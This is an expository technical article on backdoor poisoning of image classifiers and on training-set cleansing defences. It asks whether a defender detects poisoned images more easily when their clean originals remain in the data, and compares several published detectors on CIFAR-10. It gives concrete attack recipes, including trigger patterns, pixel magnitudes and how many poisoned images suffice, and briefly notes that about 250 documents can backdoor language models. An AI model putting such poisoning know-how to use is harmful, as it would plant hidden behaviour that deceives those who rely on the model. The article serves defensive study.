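# Training-set cleansing when the attacker keeps the clean originals of its poisoned images

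## How image backdoors are planted and how training sets are cleansed

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model through its training data. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary pictures correctly, but gives any picture carrying a particular mark the label the attacker chose. Training-set cleansing means finding the attacker's pictures and removing or relabelling them before training the final model. How hard this is may depend on whether the training set also contains the unaltered version of each picture the attacker doctored.

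Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, ran a typical attack on CIFAR-10. This is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. They took 500 car images and brightened alternate pixels in a chessboard pattern by 2 steps on a scale of 255, which is barely visible. They labelled these images "truck" and trained a network in the usual way. The network classified 92.1% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a network trained on clean data. When they added the chessboard pattern to test images of cars, the network classified 99.2% of them as trucks.

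The chessboard is the trigger, the pattern or object that plants the backdoor during training and activates it afterwards. Cars are the source class, the true class of the images the attacker alters, and trucks are the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to predict. Each of the 500 altered images is a poisoned image, and the correctly labelled, unaltered photograph it was made from is its clean original. The attack success rate, here 99.2%, is the share of triggered test images that the trained model assigns to the target class. Rates from different papers are only roughly comparable because papers differ on which test images they count. Xiang and colleagues used only the source class, while Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used all 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class.

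Triggers can be easy to see. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, pasted a post-it note onto pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. A self-driving car trained on these pictures could treat any stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit.

Both of these are dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned images carry a wrong label. Anyone who looked through the images labelled "truck" would find cars among them. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep a correct label. The attacker alters pictures of trucks, leaves them labelled "truck", and relies on the network to associate the trigger with that class. Some clean-label attacks only overlay a wavy pattern. Others first perturb the pictures to suppress their ordinary features, so that the trigger is easier to learn than those features.

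Poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also covers attackers who tamper with a finished model's weights. Cleansing the training set does not protect against such tampering.

### What the defender has to work with

A defender who cleanses the data before training is better placed than one who receives a finished model. Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender holds the entire suspect training set and controls the training. The defender can therefore train a throwaway, backdoored network on the suspect data to examine how it responds to each image. However, no image in the set is guaranteed to be clean, and the defender has no separate collection known to be clean. Nor can the defender rely on a drop in test accuracy to reveal the attack, as the 92.1% above shows,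 because most of the data is clean and a large network has enough spare capacity to learn the trigger as well.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender slightly more information, in the form of a trusted clean set with 30 images per class by default. It doesn't assume that the defender knows the trigger, the target class, the number of poisoned images, or even whether there was an attack. The clean set shows what ordinary cars and trucks look like, but it need not contain the clean original of any poisoned image, and a set that small rarely will.

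Even 30 images per class can be hard to verify as clean. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content and an unchanged label. The same study found that one detector built on 100 trusted images performed worse than chance when just one of those images was poisoned.

Two rates measure how well a cleansing method works. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned images it removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it removes. It is easy to improve either rate at the expense of the other. Han and colleagues tested a detector called FLARE against four clean-label attacks, and it cut the success rate of each to about 10% or less. But it also discarded so much clean data that the retrained networks were only 46% to 55% accurate.

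The true positive rate usually has to be very high, because an attack can succeed with only a few poisoned images left in the training set. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) planted backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, and *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which 50 were enough. Wang and colleagues also poisoned 1,000 images and applied a filter that removed all but 32 of them (3.2%). A network trained on those 32 and more than 43,000 clean images still had an attack success rate of 68.9%.

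Cleansing can still work when some poisoned images remain, though. In one of Tran and colleagues' experiments, 57 of 250 poisoned images escaped removal, yet the retrained network assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, barely above the 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. That backdoor was already weak before cleansing, with a success rate of 74.2%.

So the number of poisoned images that must survive cleansing for an attack to work probably depends on how strong the trigger is. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this trade-off in an exactly solvable model, a single quadratic neuron trained on Gaussian clouds of points. As the poisoned fraction π shrinks, the trigger strength α that an attack needs grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron cannot adapt its features to the data, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can, as modern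 networks do.

If a filter removes 97% of the poisoned images, cutting their number by a factor of about 33, the attacker would need a trigger nearly six times as strong to get the same result under the first law, but only about 2.4 times as strong under the second. The derivation concerns a toy model, but in the paper's experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10 and simpler image sets, networks that learned features also needed a weaker trigger at every poisoned fraction. Something similar may be true beyond images, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough for language models of very different sizes.

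### Two detectors that examine activations

Two methods from 2018 are standard comparisons in later work. Both take a network trained on the suspect data and examine its activations, the intermediate values that its later layers compute for each image.

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering method groups the last hidden layer's activations by label, reduces each group to about ten dimensions, and splits it into two clusters with k-means. The network labels both a real truck and a triggered car "truck", but it relies on different features for each, so their activations should fall into different clusters. To decide whether a cluster is poisoned, the defender can check whether it is much smaller than the other, or retrain without it and see whether the new network assigns its images to another class.

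The spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues also works one label at a time. It subtracts the label's average activation from the activation of each image, finds the direction *v* along which the remainders vary most, and scores each image by its squared component along that direction:

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(x) is the activation for image x and R̄ is the average. The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many images, starting with the highest scores, and retrains.

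Tran and colleagues prove that a cut along this direction separates nearly all the poisoned images from nearly all the clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' average activations is at least 6σ²/ε. Here σ² bounds the variance within each group, and ε is the share of the label's images that are poisoned. An attacker who halves that share therefore doubles the squared distance the guarantee requires.

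Xiang and colleagues tested both methods on the car-and-truck attack, specifying "truck" as the target class for each. They set spectral signatures to remove 1,000 images with that label. It removed 491 of the 500 poisoned images and 509 real trucks, a true positive rate of 98.2% and a false positive rate of 10.2%. (The false positive rate covers only the 5,000 clean images with the target label. Over all the clean images in the set, it would be about 1%.) Activation clustering removed 442 poisoned images and no real trucks. When Xiang and colleagues used a narrower network on an attack with the same trigger and the same two classes, the true positive rate of both methods fell to about 30%.

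Activation clustering does even worse against newer attacks. In three of the four clean-label attacks that Han and colleagues ran, it left the attack success rate at 89% to 94%, almost the same as with no defence.

### Three ways to build a poisoned training set

Xiang and colleagues made 500 poisoned images from car photographs in the training set, then deleted the originals. They could have left the originals in, or made the poisoned images from cars that were never in CIFAR-10. Let *D* be the clean training set, *S* the images the attacker picks from it, and *P* the poisoned versions of those images, with the trigger added and the target label attached. An experimenter can then build the poisoned training set in three ways.

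1. *D* ∪ *P*. The attacker doctors copies and adds them to the set, and the originals stay where they were. Chen and colleagues built their poisoned sets like this.
2. (*D* ∖ *S*) ∪ *P*. The attacker alters images in place, so each poisoned image replaces its original. Wang and colleagues define poisoning by this formula.
3. *D* ∪ *Q*, where *Q* consists of poisoned images made from a separate collection *E* that shares no image with *D*. This is the own-images attacker, who takes or gathers photographs, doctors them and submits only the doctored versions.

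For CIFAR-10, with 500 cars relabelled as trucks, the counts come out as follows.

| Construction | Labelled "car" | Labelled "truck" | Whole set | Clean originals in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies added | 5,000 | 5,500 (500 poisoned) | 50,500 | 500 |
| Images altered in place | 4,500 | 5,500 (500 poisoned) | 50,000 | 0 |
| Altered outside images added | 5,000 | 5,500 (500 poisoned) | 50,500 | 0 |

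In all three sets, one in eleven images labeled "truck" is poisoned. The counts for the first and third sets differ only in the last column, so a defender could not tell them apart by counting labels. The defender would have to discover that 500 of the car images have near-identical copies labeled "truck".

An attacker can use the same three constructions in a clean-label attack, but the numbers differ slightly. If the attacker alters 500 truck images in place, as in Han and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the "truck" label still has 5,000 images, of which a tenth are poisoned, and again no originals of the poisoned images remain.

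An insider who can edit stored data could carry out the second construction, but experiments often use it as a substitute for the third. A benchmark has a fixed set of training images, and Xiang and colleagues explain that they deleted the originals to imitate an attacker who collects images independently.

If we treat the 49,500 untouched images as the defender's data and the 500 deleted cars as the attacker's private collection, the second formula becomes the third, so the substitution is exact as far as the originals go. It is less faithful in that the 500 cars come from the same source as all the others, whereas an attacker's own photographs might differ in camera, setting or style, and those differences could help or mislead a detector.

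In the second and third constructions, the defender has a triggered car image labelled "truck" but no clean copy to compare it with. Xiang and colleagues expect cleansing to be much easier when the originals are present. How far that holds for each kind of detector is an open question. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, for instance, compare only images that share a label, and in a dirty-label attack the original has a different label from its poisoned version. The original can therefore affect those two methods only by changing what the network learns.

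## What a clean original reveals, by analysis

Xiang and colleagues deleted the clean originals because a real attacker's would typically be absent. In the supplement to their 2020 paper, they add that cleansing could in theory be "much easier" with the originals present. Their reason concerns the function that their detector maximises when it searches for a trigger.

### The peak at the true trigger

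The detector starts from a network trained on the suspect data. It takes each ordered pair of classes in turn (90 pairs in CIFAR-10), treats one as the source class s and the other as the target class t, and searches for a small pattern v that acts as a trigger between them. The score of a pattern is

J(v) = [mean of log(1 − pₜ(x − v)) over images labelled t] + λ · [mean of log pₜ(x + v) over images labelled s]

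Here pₜ is the probability the network gives to class t, and λ, normally 1, sets the balance between the two terms. Neither logarithm can exceed zero, so a good pattern brings both terms close to zero.

The second term measures how well v works as a trigger. It adds v to the images labelled "car" and rises with the network's confidence that they are trucks. An incomplete trigger can score highly on this term. When Xiang and colleagues let λ grow without limit, so that only this term counted, the search on the chessboard attack returned a few patches of chessboard instead of the whole pattern. Those patches were enough to make the network classify cars as trucks, but subtracting them from a poisoned image leaves the rest of the trigger in place.

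The first term corrects for this. It subtracts v from every image labelled "truck" and rises as the network stops classifying those images as trucks. The network should still classify a real truck correctly after any small pattern is subtracted, but it should classify a poisoned image as a car if v matches the trigger. If λ is very small, this term dominates and the search favours a v that moves every image out of the "truck" class, including real trucks.

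Now let v\* be the true trigger and x₀ a clean original, so that the poisoned image is x₀ + v\*. Subtracting the trigger gives back the original:

(x₀ + v\*) − v\* = x₀

If x₀ is in the training set, the network has learned to label that picture "car". It therefore gives "truck" a probability near 0, and the logarithm for this image is near zero, its maximum. The match is close because Xiang and colleagues train this network on unaltered originals, without random crops, flips or rotations. For this reason, they expect a high peak at v\*.

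If x₀ is absent from the training set, the network has to classify a car image it was not trained on. It will usually succeed, as it does on ordinary test images, and the detector relies on this. There is still a peak, but a lower one. The missing original may be harder to classify than an ordinary test image, because the training set contains a nearly identical picture labelled "truck". If the network fits that picture partly by memorising the car, and not only by learning the chessboard, it will lean towards "truck" on the original too.

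The second term also increases when the originals are present, because they are among the images labelled "car", and adding v\* to one of them produces its poisoned copy, which the network has learned to classify as a truck. Without the originals, the training set contains no triggered version of any remaining car, so the term depends on how well the trigger generalises. The originals can therefore add little for the chessboard, which generalises almost perfectly, but more for a weaker trigger, such as a small L-shape whose success rate was 86.1% in one of the attacks by Xiang and colleagues.

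### A worked example

Suppose 5,000 real trucks and 500 poisoned cars are all labelled "truck". With probabilities invented for this example, the network gives "truck" 0.99 for every real truck, whatever small pattern is subtracted, and for every poisoned image that still carries an effective part of the trigger. Subtracting an incomplete pattern then gives a first term of log 0.01 = −4.605. Subtracting the true trigger changes the result only for the poisoned images, which are one-eleventh of the total.

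| Probability of "truck" for the recovered original | First term at the true trigger | Gain over the incomplete pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (original in the training set) | −4.187 | 0.419 |
| 0.1 (original unseen) | −4.196 | 0.409 |
| 0.5 (original unseen) | −4.250 | 0.356 |
| 0.9 (original unseen) | −4.396 | 0.209 |

For the second term, suppose the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.95 for a triggered car it has not seen and 0.999 for one it trained on. Without the originals, the term is −0.051. With them, the probability rises for a tenth of the 5,000 cars, and the term becomes −0.046. If the trigger were weaker and the probability averaged 0.7 for unseen triggered cars, the originals would raise the term from −0.357 to −0.321.

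On these numbers, the originals make a large difference only when the network would otherwise misclassify them. If it recognises unseen cars well, the peak is almost as high without the originals as with them. The "much easier" claim therefore seems most plausible for data on which a network is far more confident about its training images than about new ones, and less plausible for CIFAR-10 with a strong trigger.

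A high peak also need not be the highest one. Real trucks make up ten-elevenths of the first term, and the logarithm has no lower limit. A pattern that reduced the network's confidence in real trucks from 0.9999 to 0.99 would therefore raise the term by about 4.2 without changing a single classification, which is ten times as much as the true trigger raises it in the example. Xiang and colleagues guard against such patterns by keeping v small. Their search starts at v = 0, climbs in small steps, and stops as soon as the pattern makes the network assign 95% of the source-class images to the target class. The search may stop before it reaches v\*, so the slope on the way up matters as well as the height at the top, but their argument about originals covers only the height.

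### What clipping does to the subtraction

Subtracting the chessboard from a poisoned image recovers the original exactly only if no pixel was clipped when the chessboard was added. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and software clips anything beyond that range. If the chessboard adds 2 to a pixel with the value 254, the result is 255 instead of 256, and subtracting 2 gives 253 instead of the original 254.

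Xiang and colleagues note that this error can never exceed the amount the trigger adds to a pixel. For the chessboard, that is at most 2 steps, which should make little difference. But they also used a cross-shaped trigger that adds 70 to a few pixels. A pixel at 230 would stop at the maximum of 255, and subtracting 70 would bring it down to 185, which is 45 steps too dark. On a bright background, subtracting the true trigger would therefore leave a dark cross where the bright one had been, and the network would not have trained on the resulting picture even if the original were in the training set.

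Clipping does not affect the second term in this way. The attacker made each poisoned image by adding v\* to an original and clipping the result, so repeating those steps reproduces the poisoned image exactly. The second term could therefore keep its whole gain from the originals, while the first term loses some.

Triggers that replace pixels are a harder case. A post-it note on a stop sign hides what was underneath, and subtracting a fixed pattern can't restore it. An original in the training set would still show what the note covered, but this objective only averages over classes and never compares an image with its own original.

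### The trigger's share of the work in a linear model

Wang and colleagues give a different argument, which does not depend on any particular detector. They take a linear classifier that computes a score wₖ · x for each class k and chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose that training succeeds to the point where the score for each training image's label exceeds every other score by at least a margin τ. If a poisoned image and its original are both in the training set, then

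(wₜ − wₛ) · (x₀ + v\*) ≥ τ, because the poisoned image has the label t

(wₛ − wₜ) · x₀ ≥ τ, because the original has the label s

Adding the two lines cancels x₀ and leaves

(wₜ − wₛ) · v\* ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the car's lead of τ and then build a lead of τ for "truck". Wang and colleagues say this "loosely suggests" that the model associates the trigger with the target class more strongly than it associates ordinary features with the true class.

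The second line requires the original to be in the training set, or the model to classify it as confidently as if it were. The paper introduces this line with an "if", so the derivation is sound. But in the paper's threat model the poisoned images replace the originals, so the attack does not guarantee the assumption behind the 2τ bound.

Without that assumption, let μ be the model's margin on the unseen original, (wₛ − wₜ) · x₀. The first line then gives only

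(wₜ − wₛ) · v\* ≥ τ + μ

With τ = 1, the trigger must contribute at least 2 if the unseen margin is 1, at least 1.2 if it is 0.2, and at least 0.5 if it is −0.5. In the last case, the model already misclassifies the car as a truck, so the trigger only has to increase truck's lead over car.

In a linear model with a fixed trigger, removing the originals weakens the bound only if the model classifies every one of them with a margin below τ. An attacker normally uses the same trigger on every image, so for a given source class (wₜ − wₛ) · v\* is a single number that has to satisfy the bound from each image. If the margins of 1, 0.2 and −0.5 belong to three cars in the same attack, that number must be at least 2. Among 500 missing originals, one with a margin of τ is enough to restore the full bound of 2τ. Wang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their inequalities.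 The argument fails for triggers that vary from image to image, such as those that warp the picture, and clipping makes even a fixed trigger vary a little.

The size of the trigger's contribution also affects spectral signatures and activation clustering, because both depend on what the network has learned. If the originals force the network to rely more heavily on the trigger, the poisoned images may stand further apart from real trucks and be easier to find. The attack could also succeed more often. For example, a new test car with a margin of 1.5 is classified as a truck if the trigger contributes 2, but not if it contributes 1.2.

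Wang and colleagues support the extension to deep networks with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the network's decision. On a triggered test image, the map highlights the trigger. That fits their argument, but a saliency map does not measure a margin, and this one does not show how the network would have behaved with or without the originals in the training set.

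### How much data one pair can replace

In a linear setting, we can compare the evidence from a single pair with that from unpaired images. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study a two-class problem in which the attacker draws its images independently of the clean training set, as an own-images attacker would. Let γ be the maximum margin of the clean data, which is the distance from the best separating straight boundary to the nearest point. A classifier with a weight vector of length at most 1/γ can then give every clean point a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

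If the trigger is no longer than γ and the training set contains enough clean and enough poisoned points, then provably no classifier within that limit can fit the poisoned set. This failure reveals the contamination. The number of points needed grows with (R/γ)², where R bounds the length of the data vectors.

When the original is present, one pair of original and poisoned copy is enough to make a short trigger impossible to fit. The score must be at most −1 for the original and at least 1 for the poisoned copy, so the trigger must raise it by at least 2. But a weight vector of length 1/γ can change the score by at most the length of the trigger divided by γ, so the pair can be fit only if the trigger is at least 2γ long. If γ is 0.5, a trigger of length 0.5 can change the score by at most 1, half of what the pair requires. This extension is not in the paper, but it follows from the two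 inequalities above and covers triggers up to twice as long as the theorem does.

The defender has to know γ for the clean data beforehand, which is difficult when only the suspect data is available. If the learner's weights had no limit, training would not reveal the poisoning. Manoj and Blum also prove that if the clean data leave some directions of the space unused, a trigger in one of those directions lets the learner fit both clean and poisoned points. With enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works. Deep networks have spare capacity, so they can probably fit contradictory pairs too.

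Under adversarial training, a version of the argument holds without a linear model. This method trains the classifier to keep its answer when any pattern from a given set is added to an image, and it counts the image as an error if one of those patterns changes the answer. If the set includes the attacker's trigger, the classifier must call the triggered picture a car to avoid an error on the original, and must call the same picture a truck to avoid an error on the poisoned copy. It can't do both, so with 500 such pairs among 50,500 training images, every network makes at least 500 errors, about 1% of the total.

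Without the originals, a sufficiently flexible network might avoid those errors. Manoj and Blum can still guarantee detection, but they have to assume that the classifier's capacity is limited and the sample is large enough. When they tried adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the training error under added patterns rose with the share of poisoned images. However, an error floor of 1% would be hard to notice if adversarial training already left an error rate of several per cent on clean data. Even a clear excess would show only that something was wrong with the set, not which images were poisoned.

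### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

All these arguments assume that the defender can recognise a trigger as foreign to the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this is impossible in general. They define a feature as any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square in the corner. By this definition a trigger is also a feature, and the defender cannot distinguish it from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack.

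They make the case with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture from another class then made the trained network more likely to predict "cat". The training pictures were reasonably plausible and not obviously part of an attack. In the other example, they left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a test picture still made the network predict "tennis ball", because of how that class looks in ImageNet. By most definitions that would count as a backdoor, even though no attacker had planted it.

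Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on some assumption, stated or not, and that each assumption can fail in its own way. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean images separate inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can design poisoned images that don't. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat.

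Their own proposal assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an extra training example changes the network's output most. To estimate feature strength, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. In seven of eight attacks, the estimates separated poisoned from clean images well. In the eighth, 5% of the images were poisoned, and networks trained on half of the training set learned the trigger so thoroughly that further examples made no difference. A randomly chosen poisoned image then ranked above a randomly chosen clean one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With subsets of 30%, the figure rose to 99%.

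The hats and the tennis ball illustrate the claim but do not prove it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) give a formal result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They consider a detector that sees the whole training set, knows exactly how clean data are distributed, and only has to decide whether an attack took place. They prove that if the number of possible images is infinite, every such detector does no better than a coin toss on some combination of clean data and attack.

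For images of a finite size, detection that works against every attack is possible in principle, but guaranteeing an error rate of 10% on images in the format of CIFAR-10 would take at least 10^3697 training images. Pichler and colleagues stress that this does not rule out detection when the defender can assume something about the data or the attacker.

The originals-present setting may be one of these. Pichler and colleagues model each training image as an independent draw, either from the clean distribution or, with some probability, from the attacker's. A set that contains both a poisoned image and its original violates this independence assumption, because each of the two largely determines the other. The proof therefore covers the own-images attacker but does not directly cover one who leaves the originals in. The attacks Khaddaj and colleagues define replace the originals, so their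 argument does not cover such pairs either.

### Whether near-identical pairs are enough to identify a backdoor

In a dirty-label attack, a clean original reveals which feature accounts for the poisoned image's label. This is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because the two images differ only in the trigger and have different labels. Photographs of tennis balls, by contrast, differ from other photographs in many ways at once, so nobody can tell from the data alone which difference accounts for their label. If clean collections rarely contain near-identical images with different labels, then "near-identical images have the same label" is the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say a defence must make.

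*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label, measured as the largest difference in any pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest such distance is 0.212, or about 54 steps out of 255. A car with the chessboard trigger is only 2 steps from its original, so the closest natural pair with conflicting labels is about 27 times as far apart.

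The choice of distance matters, though. The cross-shaped trigger changes its pixels by 70 steps, so by this measure a poisoned image is further from its original than some images of cars or cats are from images of another class. Counting the changed pixels would expose the cross but miss the chessboard, which alters half of the pixels. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to try several measures.

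*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) found duplicated images with different labels in both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. A single conflicting pair may therefore be just a labelling mistake.

Hundreds of pairs with the same difference are better evidence of an attack than any one pair. Subtracting each original from its poisoned copy would give the same chessboard 500 times, apart from clipping, and the label would change from "car" to "truck" every time. Accidental duplicates would give either no difference or unrelated differences. A defender could look for the repeated difference without training a network.

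This reasoning has clear limits:

- In a clean-label attack, the poisoned image and its original have the same label. A cat with a hat and the same cat without one are both "cat", and any collection that includes edited copies of its pictures will contain similar pairs.
- An attacker who works from the defender's own images could crop, mirror or resize them before adding the trigger. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would then miss the pairs, although a comparison of learned features, such as the one Wang and colleagues use for cleansing, might still find them.
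- An own-images attacker leaves no pairs to find, and the defender is back with the general problem that Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

None of this work measures how much the originals change a trained deep network. The peak that Xiang and colleagues describe depends on the gap between the network's confidence in an original it trained on and its confidence in one it did not train on. They argue for that gap but do not measure it. The linear arguments also do not establish how a deep network fits two nearly identical pictures with different labels. It might learn the trigger as a general rule, which would make the backdoor stronger and easier to detect, or it might memorise some of the pairs individually.

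## Experiments that estimate and subtract the trigger

Measuring the confidence gap that Xiang and colleagues argue for would require comparing training sets with and without the clean originals. Their 2020 experiments use only sets without the originals, and the results show how well a defender can estimate and subtract a trigger in that setting.

### From a suspect training set to a list of removals

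The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect set. Then, for each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the defender adjusts a pattern to increase the objective described earlier, using 256 random images from each of the two classes at each step. The search stops when the pattern makes the network classify 95% of the source class as the target class.

This gives 90 patterns of different sizes. A single pattern that moves nearly a whole class has to be large unless there is a backdoor, in which case a pattern about as faint as the trigger is enough. The defender therefore looks for an abnormally small pattern. The statistical test comes from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019), which used it to inspect finished classifiers using a small clean set.

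The test uses the reciprocal of each pattern's length, so that small patterns give large numbers. For each class c, the defender sets aside the nine reciprocals for patterns that lead to c, fits a gamma distribution to the other 81, and calculates how likely it is that the largest of nine random draws would be at least as large as the largest observed value, r:

p(c) = 1 − G(r)⁹

Here G is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted gamma. Since the smallest of ten such values will often be low by chance, a second formula corrects for that:

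p = 1 − (1 − smallest p(c))¹⁰

The defender declares an attack if p is below 0.05, which requires the largest reciprocal to exceed about 99.94% of the fitted distribution. The class with the smallest p(c) is the suspected target, and the smallest pattern leading to it is the estimate of the trigger.

Finally, the defender subtracts this one pattern from every image with the suspected target label, discards each image that the network no longer assigns to that class, and retrains on the rest. The network can assign a poisoned image to any other class, even a wrong one, and the defender will still discard it. For example, if the target class is truck and the image shows a car the network has not seen without the trigger, the defender discards it even if the network classifies it as a ship, and keeps it only if the network classifies it as a truck.

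### Eighteen attacks on two networks

Xiang and colleagues built three attacks with each of six triggers. The first used 500 images from one source class, the second 200 images from each of three classes, and the third 60 images from each of the nine classes other than the target. Poisoned images made up between 9% and 11% of the images with the target label.

The experiments used two versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, to test each attack. The wide version has 64 to 512 filters per layer. The compact version has 16 to 64, which lowers its test accuracy by about one percentage point. Without a defence, attack success rates ranged from 86.1% to 99.9%.

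The defence detected all 18 attacks on both networks and named the right target class each time. It also raised one false alarm on 12 networks trained on clean data, roughly in line with a threshold of 0.05. These are the results for the attacks with one source class, where the false positive rate counts only clean images with the target label:

| Trigger (change on a scale of 255) | Wide: true / false positive rate | Wide: attack success before → after | Compact: true / false positive rate | Compact: attack success before → after |
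|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard (2) | 94.8% / 8.4% | 99.2% → 4.9% | 93.6% / 20.9% | 99.1% → 1.9% |
| Sparse grid (3) | 97.2% / 0.3% | 97.3% → 2.7% | 100% / 9.5% | 99.5% → 0% |
| Cross (70) | 95.6% / 8.6% | 98.9% → 2.2% | 91.0% / 10.6% | 96.4% → 2.6% |
| Square, one colour (80) | 92.8% / 2.8% | 96.2% → 1.1% | 98.8% / 12.2% | 92.4% → 0.3% |
| Four pixels, one colour (80–96) | 83.0% / 0.2% | 97.0% → 3.5% | 87.8% / 5.1% | 96.0% → 3.1% |
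| L-shape (70) | 98.6% / 10.8% | 86.1% → 0.8% | 98.4% / 16.7% | 89.4% → 0.6% |

The 4.9% in the first row is the highest attack success rate after cleansing and retraining in any of the 36 runs. Test accuracy stayed about the same. The highest false positive rate, 20.9%, meant discarding over 1,000 genuine truck images, but only about 2% of the training set. Xiang and colleagues don't report variation across repeated runs, so differences of a percentage point or two between rows may be noise.

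The four-pixel trigger has the lowest true positive rate on both networks. On the wide network, the search recovered only the topmost of the trigger's four pixels. That pixel was the part the network had learned, because the undefended network misclassified 99.0% of test images when the estimated pattern was added, compared with 97.0% for the attacker's full trigger.

### How much the originals could have added

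Neither the 2020 paper nor its supplement reports a run with the originals left in. The experiments show that the defence works with the originals removed, which is the harder setting, but they do not measure how much harder it is.

These results limit how much restoring the clean originals could have helped, at least for these attacks. The true positive rate averaged 95.6% over the 18 attacks on each network, so restoring the originals could have raised it by at most 4.4 points on average and 17 points in the worst case. There was also some room to reduce the false positive rate, which averaged 4.0% on the wide network and 7.6% on the compact one. CIFAR-10 with these triggers is therefore a poor test of whether cleansing is "much easier" with the originals present.

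In a test reported in the supplement, Xiang and colleagues cleansed the one-source sets with patterns found using the 2019 detector's objective, which is the same except that it lacks the subtraction term. The true positive rate fell to 0% for the chessboard and 3.8% for the cross, and was between 43.8% and 63.0% for three other triggers. It stayed high only for the L-shape, at 96.0%.

Cleansing therefore depends heavily on the subtraction term, and a clean original would contribute mainly through that term. But the term worked with no originals in the training set. The network classified most of the recovered cars as something other than trucks, although it had never trained on them.

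The recovered cars were also not exact copies of the originals. For the chessboard, Xiang and colleagues report a squared error of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per pixel between the estimated and true patterns, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Guessing no pattern would give an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ if the error is averaged over individual colour values, or 9 × 10⁻⁵ if it is summed over each pixel's three colours. The estimate is clearly a chessboard, but subtracting it leaves an image slightly different from the original. Even if the network was trained on the original, some of its extra confidence in that image might not carry over to the recovered one.

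### Three other methods on the same data

Xiang and colleagues ran activation clustering, spectral signatures and their own earlier method, cluster impurity, on the same poisoned sets. Cluster impurity sorts the images with each label into groups by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to their activations, then blurs the images with an averaging filter. Blurring tends to destroy a small trigger while leaving a truck recognisable. If the network's prediction changes for a large share of a group, the defender removes that group.

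Xiang and colleagues gave all three methods help that the trigger-estimation defence did not receive. For activation clustering and cluster impurity, they tuned the detection threshold separately on each network, choosing the value that caught the most attacks without a false alarm on clean data. A defender who has only a suspect training set could not do this. For the cleansing step, as in the car-and-truck test described earlier, they supplied the target class to activation clustering and spectral signatures and set how many images spectral signatures would remove.

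The next table counts the attacks, out of 18, that had a success rate of at most 5% after cleansing and retraining.

| Method | Wide network | Compact network |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger estimation | 18 | 18 |
| Spectral signatures (told the target class) | 12 | 3 |
| Activation clustering (told the target class) | 11 | 9 |
| Cluster impurity (tuned threshold) | 0 | 16 |

Activation clustering was told the target class and would have done worse without it. Even with a tuned threshold, it failed to detect 11 of the 18 attacks on the wide network, so it removed no images in those cases.

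Cluster impurity failed on the wide network because it always put every image with the target label into one group. It chooses the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. If each image has 512 activations, one for each filter in the last layers, a second Gaussian adds about 132,000 parameters. With 5,500 images, the second Gaussian is worthwhile only if it raises the log-likelihood by about 103 per image. With the compact network's 64 activations, an improvement of about 1.7 per image is enough.

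On the compact network, cluster impurity was nearly as good as trigger estimation, and sometimes discarded fewer clean images. For the chessboard attack with nine source classes, it removed 96.5% of the poisoned images and no clean ones, while trigger estimation removed 98.3% of the poisoned images but also 9.5% of the clean images with the target label. Cluster impurity failed on the chessboard and square attacks with one source class. It also discarded 44% to 56% of the clean target-label images with the four-pixel trigger.

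Spectral signatures and activation clustering, by contrast, struggled on the compact network. The activations of poisoned and clean images formed visibly separate clouds on the wide network but mostly overlapped on the compact one. The true positive rate of spectral signatures on the nine-source chessboard attack fell from 98.7% to 16.9%. Activation clustering, which always makes two clusters, tended to split the real images by their natural variety, and in the worst case it discarded 45.0% of them.

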